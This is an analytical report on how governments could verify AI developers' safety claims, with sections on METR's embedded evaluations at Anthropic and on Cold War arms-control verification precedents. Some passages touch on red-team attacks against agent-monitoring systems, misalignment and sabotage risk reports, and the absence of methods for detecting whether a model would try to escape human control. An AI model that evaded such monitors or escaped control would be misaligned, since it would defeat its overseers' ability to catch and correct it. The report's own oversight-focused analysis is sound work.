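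The choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let E be the cost of sending a notice, H the harm if the other side discovers the incident by itself and assumes the worst, and q the chance that it does. Sending the notice is worthwhile if

q × H > E.

If E = 10 and H = 50, the government should send the notice when q exceeds 20%. An intrusion into a foreign ministry's network could easily meet this condition. A near miss inside an American laboratory probably would not, because China has little chance of discovering it. Governments would therefore mostly report incidents that cross borders. Yet a negotiator working on limits to AI development would learn more from near misses, which could show how well developers control their most capable models.

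If companies published their incident reports, governments would have less control over what other governments learned. Once OpenAI had published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, the US government could not keep the incident from the Chinese government. A shared standard could require other developers to publish prompt summaries of their incidents too, with the dangerous details left out. Both governments would learn much more if Chinese companies also followed the standard.

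## How much can outside reviewers see, and who can rely on their findings?

A reviewer can vouch only for what a developer lets them examine. That access ranges from testing the public product, which anyone can do, to working inside the company and examining models while they are still in training.

### What each level of access can support

| What the reviewer can examine | A claim this can support | What remains open |
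|---|---|---|
| The public product | Users can get this version to help with a cyberattack | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| An unreleased model | The model had a certain ability before launch | Whether the company released the same version |
| The model without safeguards, and its raw reasoning | The model has the ability even though it normally refuses to use it | How the company uses the model internally |
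| Internal documents | The company's conclusion follows from its evidence | Whether the evidence is complete |
| Staff and working systems | The company's controls work in practice | What happens after the reviewer leaves |
| Training, on a continuing basis | The company is keeping a promise about what it trains and how | Whether it trains anything elsewhere |

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it once, but they can't quite prove that it lacks one. They can only show that they looked hard and did not find it, which is stronger evidence if they could switch off the model's safeguards and read its reasoning.

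Open-weight models are an exception to this ladder. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can try to remove its safeguards and can repeat somebody else's test without asking Moonshot. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). American officials can therefore examine Kimi more thoroughly than Chinese officials can examine Claude, though they can't learn about Moonshot's unreleased models from Kimi's weights.

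Reviews of documents can catch errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about AI automating research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It thought the report alone did not establish the conclusion. Such a review works only if the developer is honest with the reviewer, since a company could mislead METR by leaving out unfavorable evidence.

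Someone has to attack controls to find out whether they work. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research reported on three weeks of the same kind of work at OpenAI. Both exercises exposed new weaknesses that no document would have revealed.

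### METR at Anthropic

METR has its fullest known access at Anthropic. When Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators in September, he said they could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes gives the terms:

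- Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment.
- They can use internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic cannot veto the findings.
- Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators. Anthropic cannot suppress their conclusions, but it can decide which of their evidence readers see, so it keeps some editorial control regardless of what it promised in September.

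METR published two sets of findings that autumn, based on very different access. In the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developer did not intend. They saw only the company's internal risk report and worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

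The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For negotiators, the reason for the low risk matters more than the finding itself, because a finding based on a model's limits no longer applies once the company trains a more capable model.

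The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic showed METR internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and let it question researchers. According to Brinsa's detailed account, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or three times the earlier pace would not have surprised them.

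Part of the evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model ability had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other assumptions about the tests' difficulty put the figure between 1.1 and 2.9. Conversations with staff helped less than one might expect. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for a training run.

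METR stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot examine it. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That right was broader than the one it announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun earlier. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

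Even so, METR's access let it correct an impression left by Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic called a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the speed-up was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public wording may have been accurate, but it did not show how close the figure was to two.

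The October reviewers saw one document and could publish everything they wrote about it. The November team saw training data that any competitor would want, and could not publish much of its best evidence. Its assessment was therefore better informed but harder to check. As access improves, reviewers can reach sounder conclusions but may be able to publish only a smaller share of their reasons.

A shared standard could reduce this loss. Reviewers could describe every redaction, as METR tried to do, and someone other than the developer could decide whether a passage belongs in a protected category. Reviewers can also assess the redactions, which gives readers who cannot see the redacted text the opinion of someone who can. METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk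 Report* (2026) assessed the planned redactions as well as the argument.

### Other reviewers and other companies

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture has hundreds of thousands of employees, so it could supply far more people than METR. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

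Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Evaluators with the same title at different companies could therefore have very different access.

Other developers have given outside reviewers access for shorter periods. In February and March 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also lists Amazon as a partner in its pilot assessments, but it lists no Chinese company.

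The American and British government institutes also test models before release. In late 2024, they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025, OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute models with some protections switched off and private details of how its safeguards worked. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so no developer can threaten their budgets. But developers give them access largely by choice, and neither institute has publicly described having the kind of ongoing access to staff and training that METR has. Foreign governments may also see the institutes as arms of the American and British governments, particularly the American center, given the reports that it had answered informally to a White House office.

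### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay appeared in September, before METR's two autumn reports.

METR says that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that accounting rules would force many METR staff to withdraw from an audit of Anthropic.

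METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a good deal. SE Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had financed. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

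METR has about 35 employees. If the 546 Anthropic employees who signed the July open letter were about 10% of Anthropic's staff, the company has roughly 900 employees for each of the six METR evaluators. Six people can examine a few questions well, but they can't watch everything. METR secured funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it can afford to grow.

**Power.** Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and METR cannot make it do anything.

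The last point also undermines Anthropic's comparison of the evaluators with resident bank examiners. The nearest equivalents in finance differ from METR in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | US bank supervisor | Auditor of a listed US company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Anthropic | The law | A committee of the company's board |
| Who pays | Donors; developers supply free model use | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | The company |
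| Who can end its access | Anthropic | Nobody at the bank | The company, which must disclose the change |
| Power over the company | None | Orders, fines, removal of managers | Refusal to approve the accounts |
| Who sees the findings | The public, after redactions | Mostly the bank and its supervisors | The public sees the opinion but not the working papers |

SE Gyges is clearly right about power and staff numbers, and METR has said that its early evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits. The record gives less support to the suggestion that METR goes easy on its friends. In May, October and November, it published criticism of how Anthropic supported or presented its conclusions, and in October it did so while Anthropic still had a veto. But outsiders cannot know what METR decided not to write, and METR needs the goodwill of the companies it reviews.

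Even reviewers with legal power can fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors who had access to its books and the authority to act. They had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The Accord's other signers are supposed to engage an auditor by the end of the month, before any such rules exist. Many will probably face the choice Anthropic did, between a small nonprofit with close ties to the industry and a large firm that does business with it.

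### Why good news travels badly

A foreign government will find it harder than the American public to rely on a reviewer's findings, because it did not choose the reviewer, cannot see the redacted evidence, and may suspect that the company and its home government have agreed on what to hide.

Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30% chance that an American developer is breaking an agreed rule. An honest reviewer would clear a compliant developer 90% of the time and would wrongly clear a cheating one 20% of the time. After a clean report, the official should put the chance of a breach at

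0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%.

Now suppose the official also thinks there is an even chance that the company controls the reviewer, who would then clear it regardless. The same clean report is much less reassuring:

| How the official sees the reviewer | Chance of a breach after a clean report | Chance of a breach after a critical report |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 9% | 77% |
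| 50% likely to be under the company's control | 21% | 77% |

A foreign government that suspects a company controls its reviewer has reason to doubt a favorable report but not a critical one, because a reviewer under the company's control would never criticize it. The Chinese government could therefore take METR's criticisms of Anthropic fairly seriously while discounting METR's favorable findings. But an agreement depends mostly on reassurance, so a reviewer is of limited use if foreign governments don't believe its favorable findings.

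### Checking the checkers

Investors face a similar problem with company accounts. They rely on an auditor they did not choose and on working papers they never see. They can do so partly because a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the board from inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, including those of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors stayed closed to inspection. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022. The agreement let American inspectors choose which audits to examine and see complete working papers, although they could view but not keep certain sensitive items. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits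 by two firms, and they found serious deficiencies in seven of them.

This is probably the most useful precedent for AI reviews, since it involved the same two governments, sensitive commercial files and a reviewer that one side distrusted. The Americans inspected the auditors' work instead of repeating it, which took far fewer people. But they could back their request with a strong threat, and only they carried out inspections. American developers would be much less willing to let Chinese officials inspect METR's files, which contain the details that Anthropic removed from the November assessment.

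Governments could make foreign reviews more credible in three main ways.

**Joint teams** would include reviewers from both countries, each free to publish a dissent. They would address the problem of trust directly, but few developers would admit a rival country's reviewers to their training systems. Testing models that are already public would be a more realistic start. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 to find out how differences in method affected the results. A Chinese institute could join a similar exercise that included Kimi, and no company would have to reveal secrets.

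**Mutual recognition** would spare developers from undergoing the same review twice, but a weak review in one country would affect every country that accepted it. Many aviation authorities relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. Governments also tend to limit recognition to shallow reviews. About 30 countries accept one another's security evaluations of computer products under an arrangement called Common Criteria, but automatic recognition covers only the lower levels of scrutiny, and China has not joined.

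Under **common accreditation**, each country would choose its own reviewers, who would all have to meet the same requirements. Testing laboratories already work this way. Accreditation bodies from many countries, including the United States and China, inspect one another so that one country can accept a laboratory report from another. The requirements for AI reviewers could cover technical skill and limit financial and personal ties.

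They would also have to cover security, because a reviewer trusted by several developers holds secrets from all of them. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR (2026) also reported that thieves stole a key to public models in March, and that in May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near misses, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably try harder.

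Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would let each other see all their AI research and then negotiate over anything that worried them. Neither government would have to rely on a reviewer's summary. But Anthropic would not let even the American public see much of what METR saw, so American companies seem unlikely to accept this plan soon. Technical methods that prove a claim without revealing the underlying data might eventually make such full disclosure unnecessary.

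Accreditation and mutual recognition also need something definite to certify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people are talking about auditing and verifying more than anyone can yet measure. Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that a reviewer could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for finding out whether a model would try to escape human control. An accredited reviewer could certify today that a company had run an agreed test properly. But two equally competent reviewers could still disagree about whether the model was safe, and a foreign government would have no good way to decide between them.

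## Did technical cooperation come before arms control treaties?

Technical cooperation often came before arms control treaties, but it is harder to show that it caused them. During and after the Cold War, scientists, private groups and companies worked on ways to verify compliance with agreements that governments had not yet concluded or ratified. Of the six best-documented efforts, four preceded a treaty and two ended without any agreement.

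| Technical work | Who began it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | Governments, at Sweden's urging | A complete ban on nuclear tests, signed in 1996 but still not in force |
| Seismic stations in Kazakhstan and Nevada, 1986–89 | An American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences | A vote in the US House in 1986 and a halt to US tests in 1992 |
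| Joint Verification Experiment, 1987–88 | The US and Soviet governments | Ratification in 1990 of a treaty signed in 1974 |
| Industry advice and trial inspections at chemical plants, 1986–92 | Governments and chemical companies | A ban on chemical weapons, signed in 1993 |
| Talks on checking the biological weapons ban, 1995–2001 | Governments | Rejection by the United States |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An unsigned model agreement |

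### Twenty years of rehearsal for a test ban

To police a ban on all nuclear tests, governments must tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and considered a network of up to 170 monitoring posts. Console (2025) writes in *The GSE Story* that the network would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which the Soviet Union estimated at 20 a year and the United States at 100. Governments never built the network, and the treaty they signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

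After another expert meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. The disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, on 22 July 1976. Its members came from the United States, the Soviet Union, allies of both, and countries such as India and Sweden. A Chinese expert had joined by 1986.

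The group's job was to specify a network of stations, the links between them, and the centers that would analyze their data; it did not negotiate a ban. It divided the data into two levels. Every station would routinely send a short summary of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only when another country asked for it. This kept the volume manageable when the experts were still exchanging data by telex.

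The group then tested the design three times. In 1984, stations around the world sent summaries over the weather services' communication lines. In 1991 they also sent full recordings, and experimental centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analyzed them. The third trial began in January 1995 and tested a prototype of a single international center.

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. It provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, not far from the 58 and 93 that the group had planned for its third trial. Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection methods. Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary and Console was a member, so neither is a neutral source. However, the similarity of the two networks supports their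 accounts.

Still, the group's work did not decide when governments negotiated. The United States and the Soviet Union were already discussing a complete ban in the late 1970s, but the talks broke off after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, and President Reagan's administration refused to resume them. New negotiations began only after Congress had halted American tests in 1992 and told the government to negotiate. The group's work probably helps explain why these talks took less than three years, but it could not make governments ratify the treaty. Nine countries that must ratify it before it can take effect, including the United States, still have not done so. Even so, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied since 1998.

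### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In August 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan declined. His administration argued, among other things, that nobody could reliably verify a ban.

On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organization, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around each country's main test site. American researchers established the first one in Kazakhstan on 9 July. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes the equipment and acknowledges the private foundations that paid for most of the American share. The three Kazakh stations stood 200 to 300 kilometers from the test site, with their most sensitive instruments in boreholes up to 100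 meters deep to reduce surface noise.

The US government was less welcoming. The State Department would not let a Soviet team enter Nevada in November 1986, according to a Russian history of the project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Амрамина and Пилипенко, 2018). The team had to choose its sites using material from American colleagues, and the Nevada stations did not start work until early 1988.

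The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests lasted until February 1987, so the Kazakh stations had no Soviet tests to record for their first seven months. The scientists measured background noise and later set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to learn how the rock carried seismic waves. They concluded that three such stations could detect an explosion of about 0.01 kilotons, less than a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

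The rock mattered because the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size, or yield, of Soviet tests with the formula

M = A + B log q + bias

where M is the strength of the seismic signal, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from earlier tests, mostly in Nevada. The bias term corrects for differences in rock. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. An American test in Alaska had shown how much this could matter. It had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula put it at 300.

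van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that an official American panel adopted only about half the correction that the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. Suppose the uncorrected formula doubled the apparent yield. Because the formula is logarithmic, half the correction would still leave the estimate too high by a factor of √2, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 212. The US government alleged "likely" Soviet violations for most of the 1980s. The joint project's measurements supported those seismologists who had said all along that the Soviet Union had kept to the limit.

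Амрамина and Пилипенко interviewed seismologists who had taken part and found that they had already known most of what the project showed. The project mainly affected public debate, by making it harder for politicians to claim that seismic monitoring did not work. In August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues write that the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House, though all three took part in the cooperation they describe. The Senate took six more years to agree.

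### A measurement 14 years after the signing

The Joint Verification Experiment is a weaker example of cooperation leading to a treaty, because the treaty already existed. President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, and both countries said they were observing it. But the US Senate had not approved it, and senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

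At their summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to measure one nuclear explosion at each other's test site to help settle how to verify the treaty, according to a statement from the Reagan Library (1988). The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan in September. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the experiment as the first opportunity for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together.

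The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the technicians calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. For a test in Nevada, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the 150-kiloton treaty limit. Data from distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140 kilotons for the same explosion. The difference was within CORRTEX's margin of error, but it was awkward for an administration that had called seismic methods inadequate.

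Those methods were also better than officials admitted. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining several independent methods reduces the error. With Z methods that are each accurate to within a factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z).

Combining three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Even with a factor-of-two uncertainty, a country could not rely on measurement error to hide cheating, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and the same chance of being measured above 600.

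The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiment's success led to ratification. The experiment certainly helped officials end the dispute over measurement, but Van der Vink and Paine argue that this dispute was never the real obstacle, because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, since inspectors have to drill the hole beforehand. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw this as an advantage, because working on CORRTEX took time away from work on a complete ban.

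Paine had worked on the House measure and then joined the NRDC, so he had taken sides. But the official's account supports him on this point. A government that does not want limits on AI can likewise keep asking for more research into how to verify them.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

A ban on chemical weapons has to cover ordinary industry. Phosgene, for example, was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors therefore need to visit commercial plants, whose owners have trade secrets to protect.

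The chemical industry took an active part in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, published by India's National Authority for the convention. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a Federation of American Scientists paper arguing for ratification, says that American companies helped draft the rules on reporting, inspections and confidential information, and tested the procedures themselves. Governments also held trial inspections. Records of the Conference on Disarmament list an Australian paper of February 1992 on a trial at a plant in the category that includes phosgene, and another on a survey of the country's chemical industry. Such trials would have shown inspectors which records they needed and companies what a visit would reveal.

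Practical work also made challenge inspections, the most controversial kind, seem less threatening. A challenge inspection lets one country demand a visit to a site where it suspects another of cheating. Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, noted that negotiators first imagined these inspections as dramatic confrontations, but that the idea became less confrontational as they worked out the procedures.

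But there were other strong reasons for the convention, and industry produced none of them. The United States had proposed mandatory challenge inspections in 1984, before industry joined the talks. The negotiations gained momentum when the UN announced that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. The Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections in 1987, under Gorbachev, and the United States gave up its demand to keep a small stockpile in 1991, after the Gulf War.

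The chemical industry's contribution to the Chemical Weapons Convention is easier to see after the signing. When the US Senate considered the convention in 1997, opponents warned at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that foreign competitors would use inspections for industrial espionage. The main chemical manufacturers' association could answer that its members had helped write the protections. Its members included many of the roughly 140 companies most likely to face routine inspections. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26.

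### A protocol that industry did not want

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. Government experts studied possible ways to verify compliance in 1992 and 1993, and in 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations. Many saw the new Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for the protocol, and Dando and Whitby (2025) write that this view was one of the US government's concerns.

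Drug companies were much less willing than chemical companies to accept inspections. The American drug industry's association supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected cheating, but opposed routine visits, which it thought would put trade secrets at risk. A badly handled official visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had added to the industry's reluctance. The industry also insisted on managed access, which lets a site limit what inspectors see. This helped weaken the planned inspections, which gave American officials another reason to doubt them.

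On 25 July 2001, the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk. According to the U.S. State Department (2001), he denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. NTI, an organization that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that a review under the new Bush administration had found 37 serious problems with the text. The United States was the only country to reject it, but all 56 participants had to agree, and the negotiations collapsed that summer, as Whitehair and Brugger describe in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

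Industry's objections therefore contributed to the failure but do not fully explain it. Biological weapons were also harder to verify than chemical ones. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous organism with the same equipment that others use to make vaccines, so inspectors may find nothing conclusive even at a site where a violation occurred. AI is closer to biology than to chemistry in this respect, because a developer can use the same chips and much of the same software for permitted and forbidden work.

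Some Americans concluded that companies should be more involved. After the talks failed, CSIS, a Washington think tank, asked more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the drug and biotechnology industries to plan trial inspections, and cited the chemical industry's earlier role as an example.

### Methods that nobody used

The Trilateral Initiative came closer to success. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to place plutonium and uranium from weapons under permanent international monitoring without revealing how the weapons were built. They held 98 joint events in six years, according to the IAEA's *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

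Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes a method in which an instrument would take full measurements of a sealed container, but an "information barrier" would let inspectors see only whether the contents passed or failed each test. To pass as weapons-grade, for example, plutonium had to contain at least ten times as much of the isotope plutonium-239 as of plutonium-240. Its mass also had to exceed an agreed minimum.

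The three parties chose to have inspectors confirm only that a container held weapons-grade material. Confirming that it came from a warhead would have meant checking the warhead's design, which would have exposed more secrets. As a working guide, they assumed that a country would have to withdraw 1% of the monitored stock before the loss mattered strategically, and they based the number of checks on that figure.

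By November 2001, Russia and the United States were close to accepting a model agreement and had largely settled the arrangements for one storage site in each country. But the new governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin were less interested than their predecessors. In 2002 the parties declared the project a success and closed it. Neither country then signed an agreement to put the system into use. The project had never set a target for how much material either country would submit, so both could stop without breaking a promise.

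Shea ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, and he and a colleague later argued that the model agreement could still be the basis for a new one (Shea and Rockwood). That may be true, but the initiative ended almost 25 years ago.

### Was it all due to Gorbachev?

The main objection to crediting technical cooperation for the treaties is that political change could have produced both. The timing fits this explanation. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, stopped nuclear testing in August, and allowed American instruments near his main test site 14 months after taking office. Scientists could hardly have arranged that access without him, because the Soviet defense ministry opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests.

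An earlier attempt failed when political conditions were worse. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States decided it could not supply the equipment, although the scientific case for the station had not changed.

However, scientists also influenced Gorbachev. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who signed the 1986 agreement for the Soviet Academy, had been discussing arms control with Americans since 1983 and became one of Gorbachev's close advisers. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), von Hippel recalls that Velikhov's American partners hoped their Soviet colleagues were influential but did not know whether they were. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) finds that this international network had considerable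 success in shaping Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defense during the 1980s. After 1989 its members were freer to campaign but less effective, apparently because their influence had depended on reaching the few people who made the decisions.

Gorbachev's role doesn't explain everything either. He could not persuade Reagan to stop testing, and the American moratorium came in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. By then politicians could point to working stations and a tested network design. A 1989 article in Physics Today reported that some officials saw independent scientists as "scouts" who mapped technical ground that governments could later occupy quickly. This is probably the best account of what preparation did. It saved time once leaders wanted an agreement and deprived opponents of one argument.

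Leaders who want an agreement can also sign one without much technical preparation. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 without anything like the years of joint trials held for the test ban. The treaty brought the first routine on-site inspections, but it covered only missiles and launchers. An American official explained at the time that checking the destruction of the warheads would be too intrusive. The Trilateral Initiative later developed methods to solve part of that problem. Preparation may therefore have more effect on how much a treaty can cover than on whether governments sign one.

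None of the six cases shows that preparation is enough by itself. The biological protocol and the Trilateral Initiative show that it can fail even after years of work. The true failure rate is probably higher than two in six, because historians write less about projects that led nowhere.

Most AI standards also lack the collaboration between rival countries' scientists that all three nuclear testing projects had. Those scientists worked on the same measurements, so each government could ask its own experts whether to believe the results. Chinese officials have no experts of their own involved in METR's work at Anthropic. A joint test of an open-weight model by American and Chinese researchers would be closer to the stations in Kazakhstan. Like them, it might teach specialists little but still show politicians that cooperation was possible.

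AI standards will also have less time to develop. The seismologists could refine their methods for 20 years because the rock they studied stayed the same, whereas a test of AI abilities can become useless within a year or two. Companies that want to prepare for an agreement should therefore focus mostly on the parts of standards that stay useful for longer, such as common data formats, rules for access, and procedures for replacing old tests.

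## What did nuclear inspectors need beyond a country's own declarations?

Nuclear inspectors needed to measure declared material themselves and to look for material that a government had not declared. They could measure declared material from the early 1970s. They gained most of their rights to look for undeclared material after 1991, when inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program while passing its regular inspections.

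### Checking the books against the storeroom

The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to put all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, which work in five steps:

1. The government sends the agency the design of each nuclear plant, and inspectors check that the real plant matches it.
2. The plant's operator measures what arrives, what leaves and what remains, and the government reports the totals.
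3. Inspectors count containers, measure some of them, and take samples for laboratory analysis.
4. Between visits, seals show whether anybody has opened a container, and cameras record what moves.
5. The agency compares the government's reports with the operator's records and with its own findings, and asks about any differences.

The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which cites such monitoring as a precedent for checks on AI chips. Inspectors need several methods because a country can cheat in several ways. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists some, such as borrowing material from another plant for the day of an inspection or replacing missing fuel with dummies.

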